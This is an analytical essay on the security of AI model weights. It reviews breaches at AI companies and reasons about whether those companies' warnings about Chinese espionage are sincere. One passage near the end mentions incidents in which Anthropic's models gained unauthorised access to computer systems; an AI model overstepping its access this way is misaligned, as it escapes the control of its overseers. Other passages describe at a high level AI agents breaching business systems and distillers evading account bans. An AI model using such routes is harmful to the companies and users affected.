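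The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and said that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and more than 100 experts contributed to it.

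One theft of model weights slightly qualifies the finding. In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and AI-made images, confirmed a break-in to its code repositories, and the weights of its image models were soon circulating online. A spy agency would have had little interest in those models.

For the closed models of the leading developers, the finding still holds in early December 2026. In the incidents made public this year, people used a model without permission, read business records, or allegedly recorded conversations. Nobody has shown that any of them copied the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have each said the same about their own incidents. Their statements are some evidence, but how strong depends on how good their logs are.

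The best-known leak of a large developer's weights resembled a breach of an access agreement more than a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites that hosted the files, said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and kept approving researchers.

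The leak is weak evidence about Meta's defences, because Meta had chosen to send copies to many people it did not control. Its open release of Llama 2 four months later is more informative. A company that thought it would be a disaster for China to have its weights would have tightened its approval process or stopped sharing them, so Meta evidently did not think this, at least for models of that quality.

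### Employees who left with files

The clearest case with a link to China involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies while taking confidential information from Google. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They did not include model weights, but a country short of AI chips would still have good reason to want the files.

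Ding began copying files in May 2022. Google did not find out until December 2023, about 19 months later, and at first it noticed only a more recent transfer. Ding told a company investigator that the files were a record of his own work and that he had no plans to leave. Google discovered the earlier copying only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It cut off his access, searched his past activity and went to the FBI, which searched his home within about a week. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

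Google took more than a year and a half to understand what had happened, then responded quickly. The delay suggests that its monitoring of staff was weak in 2022 and 2023, when it already had one of the largest security teams in the industry. Google has never warned much about China, so the case is not evidence of hypocrisy. The delay also makes the other developers' silence less reassuring, especially since Ding left records on Google's own systems that investigators could eventually read, while an employee who memorises a training method leaves no such records.

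xAI's case moved much faster. In August 2025, it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI said it had found the copying through a review of its security logs. It filed the suit roughly five weeks after the alleged copying, and a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These were allegations in a civil suit, and the temporary order did not settle whether they were true.

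The alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, so the case doesn't show whether xAI fears China, but it does give a benchmark for speed. When xAI thought a commercial competitor was about to gain, it checked its logs, hired lawyers and got to court in little over a month. A company that says China is the greater danger should be able to move at least that fast when the thief might be working for China.

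### Break-ins from outside

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the board, and told staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government.

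While working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security.

The decision not to tell the FBI is more troubling than the break-in. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but a private company has limited means of finding out who a hacker works for, and a hacker with no government connections can still sell what he takes. The FBI might have recognised the intruder from other cases. Asking would have taken some staff time and risked a leak. The decision didn't contradict OpenAI's 2025 warning to the White House about China, which came later. But Altman had been warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project since 2017, so the possibility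 can't have been new to the company.

Anthropic's first widely reported case of 2026 involved Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected organisations in April because of the model's hacking ability. That same month, Bloomberg reported that a small group, including a contractor, had been using the model without permission. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems.

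Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the unauthorised users reached Mythos with the help of information from a breach of Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers. Criminals had got into Mercor through an earlier breach of LiteLLM, software that many companies use to connect to AI models, and had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data.

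Nobody copied the weights, so the incident is not evidence about how well Anthropic guards them. But it is directly relevant to Anthropic's fear of misuse, because the company's paper on China a month later used the same model, Mythos, as an example of the danger. If a few curious people could reach Mythos through a supplier, a Chinese intelligence officer probably could have too and, unlike them, would not have told a journalist. The incident is also consistent with the weak vetting of contractors that Anthropic disclosed that August.

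In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They reached salary records, internal messages and some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed accepted standards for security research.

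According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. That is much faster than Google's detection time of 19 months. But Cathedral had no reason to hide for long, and "some of the activity" implies that the monitoring missed the rest.

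Anthropic also said nobody had reached its source code or its weights. A company can reasonably guard its sales records less carefully than its models, so getting into the sales records in 12 hours does not show that the models are easy to steal. The internal messages are more worrying, because employees discuss their work in them and a valuable training method can fit into a few sentences. OpenAI lost design details this way in 2023. Anthropic has not said whether the messages Cathedral could read included any technical discussions.

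### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. His trial begins on 20 January 2027, and he has not been charged with espionage, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

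OpenAI used its own models to study the device and work out where it had come from, then reported it to the FBI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. OpenAI added one afterwards, and the FBI says it filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

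The complaint says someone installed the device on about 28 September, which would mean that OpenAI found it within two days. But Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays a CNBC report that prosecutors have since said they found dozens of recordings from OpenAI, made throughout September, on Alfozan's computer. Many reportedly included discussions of possible trade secrets. If the report is right, somebody was recording for weeks before OpenAI noticed.

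OpenAI has not said how its staff found the recorder. If they found it during a routine search for listening devices, that would be good evidence that OpenAI was taking spies seriously, because regular searches cost money and most companies don't do them. But they may have found it by luck, for instance while fixing the television.

Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked it to "winning the global super intelligence race". The public evidence that a foreign government was involved is much weaker than this suggests. Prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but his lawyers say the prosecution has admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged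 spying case* reports that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in late November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors say they are still investigating.

For this test, what the case revealed about the building matters more than whether Alfozan is guilty. An executive conference room where people regularly discussed OpenAI's most confidential plans had no camera, 18 months after the company had warned the White House about Chinese espionage. A camera is one of the cheapest security precautions. A company might leave cameras out because executives dislike being filmed, but then it needs another way to know who goes in.

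### Copying through outputs

The distillation campaigns belong in a separate category because they involved no break-in. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations in February 2026, Google's threat researchers described similar attempts against its Gemini models. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

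According to that article, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. The article also describes how hard the campaigns were to stop. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with an official advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names the six companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and says they have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. It recommends that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, and share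 what they learn with each other.

The agencies can see intelligence that nobody outside government can, but parts of the advisory are careless. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly copied is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These mistakes don't undermine the main accusation, which the companies' own records support, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what and when.

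The agencies' most telling claim is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train a model called Kimi-K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, nine months after barring Chinese-owned customers and four months after publicly accusing Moonshot of distillation. If the claim is correct, Anthropic's precautions failed to stop a company it had already accused.

That failure doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere about its fear of copying. Anthropic would have failed that prediction if it had sold access in bulk without checking buyers, or kept serving accounts it had linked to the rival, but being deceived doesn't count as either. It has built systems to recognise copying, tightened its checks on the kinds of account that copiers used most, and started work on making its outputs less useful for training. The question now is how much it will inconvenience honest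 customers, since any measure strict enough to stop a determined copier will sometimes affect them too.

Successful distillation also gives a company less reason to pay for protecting the weights of a model that anyone can buy access to. Just Security reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. A thief who stole the newest weights could close that gap until the next release, so one theft would be worth roughly seven months. If distillation reduced the gap to two months, the same theft would be worth only two. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, says that stolen weights could erase years of advantage. That seems too much for a single theft when the whole gap is seven months, though a thief with lasting access might do that much damage.

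This reasoning does not apply to a model that the developer keeps to itself, because distilling a model requires being able to question it. To get an unreleased model, a rival would realistically have to steal the weights or find a way in, as the Mythos users did. Weight security therefore matters most for the models that companies consider too dangerous to sell, and their warnings about China are mostly about these models. A stolen copy also works immediately, while a distiller still has to train its own model and may not gain much. Just Security concedes that outsiders find it hard to measure how much ability any distillation campaign transfers.

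Companies also have more reason to publicise distillation than break-ins. Reporting a distillation campaign makes a developer look like the victim of dishonest customers and supports its requests for government help, while reporting a break-in makes it look careless. Companies may therefore publicise copying promptly and in detail but say as little as possible about break-ins, and the record so far seems to fit this pattern. OpenAI took its complaint about DeepSeek to Congress but did not tell the FBI about the 2023 hacker.

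### What the company does afterwards

How a company responds to a break-in is better evidence of what it believes than whether it suffers a known one, because the company chooses its response, while a known break-in depends partly on luck and on the attacker. An act that takes money or effort is better evidence than a statement for the same reason.

If a company that fears foreign spies and one that does not are equally likely to suffer a visible break-in, a break-in doesn't help an observer tell them apart. But suppose the fearful company would report a break-in to the FBI 80% of the time, and the other 40%. An observer who started with even odds and then learned that a company had not reported its break-in should raise the probability that it lacked the fear from 50% to 75%. These percentages are invented, but a real difference seems likely, because reporting takes little effort and gives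 access to intelligence that companies say they need.

OpenAI's two cases are the best comparison because they involve the same company. In 2023 it did not report the intrusion, and the public did not learn of it for more than a year. In 2026 it went to the FBI, police made an arrest nine days after the discovery, and OpenAI confirmed the incident four days later. The 2026 response was a marked improvement, but some of it would have happened anyway, because there was a physical device, a suspect still working in the building and a court case that would have become public. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since its competitors would have liked to hear those meetings too.

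The amount a company spends after an incident would be more convincing evidence than the speed of its response, but none of the companies has published that figure. The camera at OpenAI probably cost a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's reported transfer of engineers to security came in August, before anyone found the recorder, and Anthropic began reassigning 150 engineers before the unauthorised use of Mythos became public. Both moves are stronger evidence of worry about theft than a later response would have been, because a company that spends money just after an embarrassing headline may only want to calm its customers.

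A quick response to an incident is also limited evidence of good security. Anthropic closed off Cathedral's access within a day, but closing a known hole is the easiest part. It matters more whether Anthropic then looked for the same weakness in its other suppliers' software, particularly as the Mythos incident had involved a supplier six months earlier. Two incidents of the same general kind in one year suggest that Anthropic had not applied any lessons from the first across the company, although the systems were different and it was adding suppliers quickly.

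A company could make its responses much easier to judge by publishing four dates after each serious incident: when the incident began, when the company noticed it, when the company told the authorities, and when the company finished the repairs. A thief would learn almost nothing from these dates once the repairs were complete. Publishing them would also reduce the penalty for honesty, because a company that quickly discovered several incidents would look better than one that found a single intruder after two years.

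| Case | What the taker got | Who | How it came to light | Company's response | Evidence about fear of a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Design details from staff discussions | An unidentified hacker | Press report in 2024 | Told staff and board, but not the FBI or the public | Fairly strong evidence of low concern at the time |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Full model weights | Someone with a copy meant for researchers | Public posting within about a week | Takedown notices, then open release of the next model | Strong evidence that Meta did not fear others having the weights |
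| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Files on AI chips and data centre software | Linwei Ding, convicted in 2026 | Google's investigation, after about 19 months | Cut off access and went to the FBI | Weak, since Google had stated little fear |
| xAI, 2025 | Files about Grok, allegedly | A former engineer bound for OpenAI | Review of security logs, according to xAI | Sued in about five weeks | None, but a benchmark for speed |
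| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | A small group including a contractor | Press report | Investigated | Counts against Anthropic on misuse |
| Anthropic business systems, October 2026 | Salary records, messages, some customer details | Cathedral, a security startup | Partly Anthropic's monitoring, partly Cathedral's report | Closed access the same day and disputed the risk | Weak either way |
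| OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Recordings of meetings, allegedly | An engineer who has pleaded not guilty | Staff found the device | Went to the FBI, added a camera, dismissed the engineer | Some evidence of more concern than in 2023 |

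## Deciding what a shortfall shows about a company's beliefs

Anthropic's protection is one or two levels below what its warnings about China call for, and OpenAI is probably about as exposed. A shortfall like this would prove a company insincere only if no sincere company could have ended up with the same security, though critics often treat it as proof.

For this test, a company is sincere if the people who set its priorities think the danger is about as likely and as serious as the company says in public.

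### Why one choice cannot reveal a belief

Economists who infer preferences from choices have long faced a similar problem. In the 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen objected to the theory's use of a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asked, in a passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that Sen thought a choice could be a compromise among several considerations, including but not limited to the chooser's own welfare. A security budget is often a compromise among what the leaders fear, what investors will accept, what engineers will tolerate and how badly the company wants to beat its competitors.

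The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2011) made a different criticism in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, arguing that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam eats next.

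An economist assumes that shoppers know what they are buying and infers from their choices what they want. The security test reverses this, because a critic assumes that an AI company wants to keep its lead over China and infers from its spending what it believes about spies. Either inference can fail if the assumption is wrong. Berneman (2016) argues in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that even together, beliefs and preferences are not sufficient to explain a choice. An AI company's choices also depend on what it is able to do. For example, it cannot buy a chip that nobody makes, whatever its budget.

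A company considering one protective measure should buy it if

p × r × L > c

- p is how likely the company thinks the rival is to attempt a theft.
- r is how much the measure lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- L is the loss the company counts.
- c is the cost of the measure, including lost speed.

If a company refuses a security measure, an outsider learns only that the company probably expected it to save less than it cost. Suppose the measure costs $50 million and a theft would cost the company $10 billion. One company thinks China is 90% likely to attempt a theft, but that the measure would lower the chance of success by only half a percentage point, so it expects to save $45 million. Another thinks China is only 1% likely to try, but that the measure would lower the chance of success by 40 points, so it expects to save $40 million. Both companies refuse the measure, and outsiders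 can't tell from that decision that the first fears China and the second doesn't.

Economists call this an identification problem, because different combinations of hidden causes fit the evidence equally well. Seeing more budgets of the same kind would not solve it. An outsider needs either a choice where the cost and benefit are fairly clear, or evidence other than choices. Beck notes that critics of revealed preference theory want to use psychological evidence and people's own reports as well as their choices. For an AI company, the most useful reports would be internal memos and board minutes from when the leaders set the budget, because the leaders had less reason then to impress the public.

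### Seven explanations for the same shortfall

Several of these explanations could be partly true of the same company.

| Explanation | What else we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The stated fear is not sincere | The company mentions China mainly when it wants something, and skips even cheap protection |
| Losses fall on other people | Spending follows the risk to profits, and rises when a theft would bring penalties |
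| A private firm cannot yet reach the top level | The company has the protection it can buy, and asks for help with the rest |
| Security costs speed, and speed seems to matter more | The company adopts measures that don't slow it down, and wants rules that also bind its competitors |
| Today's model will soon be outdated | Protection improves with each model, and the company is already preparing for later ones |
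| Leaders believe the warning, but the organisation does not act on it | Protection is uneven, and gaps close once leaders hear about them |
| Defences are better than disclosed | Reviewers with access give higher ratings than reviewers without it |

An expensive act is evidence that a company's stated fear is sincere. Anthropic gave up sales to Chinese-owned companies, though its competitors were free to sell to them. It would have been less likely to do this if it had no fear of China. When a company lacks a cheap precaution that outsiders could see, the cause may be carelessness rather than insincerity, because a company that only wanted to look worried would have adopted it.

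A small security budget makes sense for a company if most of the losses from a breach would fall on other people, but this is an awkward defence for a company that says it is racing to protect democracy. It also cannot excuse a company for skipping protection that would be worth buying for the sake of its own profits.

Private firms need government help to defend against states. Even Brianna Rosen, a critic of the companies, thinks they would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise, according to Mehta. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, recommends a lead federal agency to support AI security. The need for government help explains why a company has not reached SL5, but not why it is at or below SL3. It is also a weak excuse for a company that has not started preparing, since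 *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

AI Lab Watch thinks SL5 would slow development so much that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. Companies have put similar reasoning in writing. The OpenAI policy that AI Lab Watch reviewed let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI had to announce the change and remain more protective than that developer.

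How much a slowdown matters depends on the rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that slowed down by 10% for a year would lose 1.2 months of progress, which is 10% to 20% of that lead over China. If a theft would wipe out the lead, the slowdown is worth accepting when it cuts the chance of theft by more than 10 to 20 percentage points. But 1.2 months is 40% of a three-month lead over another American company. A company that refuses the slowdown may therefore sincerely fear China but worry more about a domestic competitor. If so, it is publicly justifying its speed by citing the rival that worries it less.

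A company might spend little on security because it expects today's model to be outdated soon. This reasoning is strongest for models already on sale. It is weaker for training methods and for unreleased models, which The Cipher Brief describes as the main target, and it fails if an intruder stays inside the company's systems.

Poor organisation plausibly explains some of Anthropic's gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its company-wide security effort that April had failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. However, leaders control budgets and can order checks, so leaving a gap open once they know about it is their choice.

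A company that appears to fall short may also have secret defences. Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its safety and security roadmap. All full-time employees can see the complete version, so it would be hard to hide that the public version was seriously misleading. But secret defences cannot explain a weakness that the company admits.

### Weighing the explanations with numbers

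Suppose 200 AI companies have warned about China, and 100 of them are sincere. Even a sincere company can have a shortfall for the reasons above, so suppose 70 of the sincere companies have one, compared with 95 of the insincere companies. An outsider who learns only that a company has a shortfall knows that it is one of these 165, of which 95 are insincere. This raises the chance that the company is insincere from 50% to about 58%.

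Now suppose a company refuses a cheap, effective measure. Perhaps 10 of the sincere companies would do this, compared with 50 of the insincere ones. An outsider who sees the refusal should raise their estimate of the chance of insincerity to 50 in 60, or about 83%.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has a sample of companies whose real beliefs are known. The result also depends on what the outsider thought beforehand.

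| Chance of insincerity beforehand | After seeing a shortfall | After seeing a cheap measure refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 58% | 83% |
| 80% | 84% | 95% |

Adopting the cheap measure is weaker evidence about a company's sincerity than refusing it. In the example, 90 sincere companies and 50 insincere ones adopt it, so the chance of insincerity falls only from 50% to about 36%. Many companies with no fear of China would still adopt it to keep out criminals.

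Multiplying the effects of several pieces of evidence works only if each piece adds new information. If every company that refuses the cheap measure also has a shortfall, then once we know a company has refused, learning about its shortfall adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 83%. Multiplying the two effects would wrongly raise it to 87%.

News coverage makes it easy to count one shortfall several times. Mehta and Faisal, for example, both relay the same Financial Times report. An outsider who counted three articles about one report as three separate shortfalls would reach 71% instead of 58%. Several missing controls can also share a cause, such as an understaffed security team, so together they may be much weaker evidence than a calculation that treats them as independent would suggest.

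### The observations that help most

The best evidence comes from shortfalls that the innocent explanations cannot easily account for. Suppose a measure costs $1 million and would lower the chance that a theft attempt succeeds by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, refusing the measure makes sense only if the company thinks an attempt is less than 0.1% likely. A company that believes China is determined to steal its models cannot think an attempt is that unlikely. This calculation counts only the company's own losses, so disregard for other people's losses cannot explain the refusal.

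The leaders might still not know about the measure, so not adopting it is stronger evidence of what they believe if someone had recommended it to them. It is also best to look for measures that outsiders would not have noticed at the time, because a company that wants to seem worried has less reason to pay for those.

Orders for equipment that takes years to deliver are also good evidence of what a company believes, because neither lost speed nor the current lack of SL5 technology is a good excuse for not placing them. AI Lab Watch thinks that preparing for SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It suggests that companies focus for now on work that AI won't speed up much later. A company could therefore reasonably put off some software until its models can write it cheaply, but it has less excuse to put off a building.

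A company's support for binding rules helps to test whether competition explains its weak security. If it skips security only because its competitors would overtake it, it should want a law that makes all of them slow down together. Support for a rule that would force the company to improve its own security is better evidence than support for one it already meets, which a market leader may back to burden smaller competitors. AI Lab Watch also suggests that companies say what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. That would help separate a company that thinks its security is good enough from one that thinks competition prevents it from doing better.

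A company's response to warnings helps show whether it didn't know about a security shortfall or chose to accept it. Investigators need to know what the warning said, who received it and what changed afterwards. Companies don't always provide this evidence. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it before incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to computer systems. Those incidents did not involve stolen model weights, but the same question would be useful after a theft.

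### Anthropic in December 2026

Anthropic has much to explain because its warnings are strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But the danger does not always involve theft. In a 2026 statement on open-weights models, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret" for China's army and security ministry. Protecting Anthropic's weights would do little about a model China built itself, but a stolen model would serve the same purposes.

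Anthropic's preparations are mixed evidence of its beliefs. According to its roadmap, in May it postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on broader improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". But by October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, and had examined which systems would take longest to change. This was a serious attempt to settle a question that others mostly argue about. Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not built the matching physical security, because it gave other work priority.

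Anthropic's dates are harder to defend, because by its own forecast it could have a model that China would badly want months before it finishes its planned security work. It thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its target for hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. It added a goal for the physical security of data centres only in October 2026.

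A defender could reply that Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks partly for this reason. A critic could answer that six weeks is too short for most of the physical work.

Anthropic's support for binding rules is better evidence of its beliefs. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of powerful models and for strong security standards to protect developers' weights. Anthropic (2026) published a framework of legal duties alongside that essay in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework includes weight security requirements, civil penalties for false statements and government power to block risky models. A company bluffing about theft would take a risk by asking for these rules. However, Amodei's list of proposals did not name a security level, and a law requiring protection only against criminals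 would cost Anthropic much less than one requiring protection against China.

Reasonable judges could weigh this record differently. They could treat everything Anthropic did in 2026 as one piece of evidence, to avoid counting related evidence twice. A sympathetic judge might think a sincere company was three times as likely as an insincere one to have this record, given the delay, the reassignment of 150 engineers, the admission of weakness and the proposed rules. Starting from the example's 58% chance of insincerity, that judge would lower it to about 31%. A sceptic might think the record only 1.2 times as likely from a sincere company, because the same acts also served safety, reliability and Anthropic's reputation, and because its vetting of contractors was weak. The sceptic would put the chance of insincerity at about 53%.

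Anthropic's stated fears seem more likely to be sincere than a bluff. It volunteered damaging information and asked for rules that could limit it, and a bluffing company would be unlikely to do either. But its choices also suggest it has often put keeping up with other American companies ahead of being able to stop China.

### OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI is harder to judge because it has said less about theft than about China catching up. Its policy provides little help, because AI Lab Watch thinks the security standard for models rated High is too vague to check, though it sounds like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI also promised in that standard to publish summaries of its security findings. AI Lab Watch doubts this will happen, saying OpenAI has ignored similar commitments.

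OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Delaying a release can cost sales, so the decision is some evidence that OpenAI takes misuse seriously, but much weaker evidence that it takes theft seriously. Holding back a model keeps customers from misusing it, but gives a spy more reason to steal the weights. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's statement that month that it had no plans to release its stronger "Model 2".

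OpenAI's position on binding rules is mixed. In 2025, it wanted federal law to override state AI laws and showed little enthusiasm for government controls on model weights. By December 2026, it also wanted to pace the development of the most capable models, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A slower pace would give OpenAI more time to improve its security but would not oblige it to do so.

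The most damaging evidence is the claim by Reuters' sources that employees had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders for years. If that is true, the leaders cannot say that nobody told them. The tighter access rules and the reported transfer of engineers to security in 2026 count in OpenAI's favour.

A judge who trusts those sources might think such a long delay twice as likely from an insincere company as from a sincere one. That would raise the chance of insincerity from 58% to about 73%. Another judge might stay at 50%, thinking that OpenAI never expressed enough fear of theft for the shortfall to count against it and that the changes in 2026 roughly cancel out the earlier delay.

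The public evidence does not settle which judge is right. Dated records of the warnings and OpenAI's responses would help most. An inspection could show whether OpenAI's defences are better than it has disclosed, but not why the company took so long to improve them.

### A sincere company can still have a bad argument

A company may believe its warnings but be wrong to think that building AI quickly is a good response to them. Whether it is a good response depends partly on how likely a theft is.

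Suppose that China would take 30 months to build a dangerous model by itself. An American company would also take 30 months at an ordinary pace, but only 18 if it raced. If the company raced and kept the model secure, it would gain a year's lead. If China stole the model immediately, both would have it a year sooner than otherwise, with a year less to make it safe. Racing is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × A > q × B

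where q is the chance of theft, A is the value of a year's lead, and B is the harm of both sides having the model a year early. If A and B are equal, the chance of theft has to be below 50%. If the harm is twice as large as the value of the lead, it has to be below about 33%.

In the earlier example of a thief who keeps trying, the company spent $174 million on security and still faced a 78% chance of theft. At that risk, a year's lead would have to be worth more than three and a half times the harm for racing to make sense. AI Lab Watch also warns that if a thief can immediately copy AI models that greatly speed up research, the developer cannot give safety much priority without being overtaken.

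A company could reply that slowing down would achieve nothing, because another American company would build the model and China would steal it from that company instead. This may be true, but it is a better argument for security rules that cover every leading developer than for one more company to race with weak security.

Theft also does not undermine every reason for building advanced AI. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that safer practices can succeed and so encourages other companies to adopt them. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies could still copy good practices if China stole Anthropic's weights. But Amodei accepts that the leading company has more of this influence, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If theft is likely, that extra speed does more harm.

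An insincere company could also have a sound argument. Suppose a company warns about China only to win government contracts, but protects its models extremely well to preserve its profits. Its motives would not make the models easier to steal. A legislator deciding whether to help a company stay ahead of China should therefore care more about whether it can keep its models secure than whether it is sincere.
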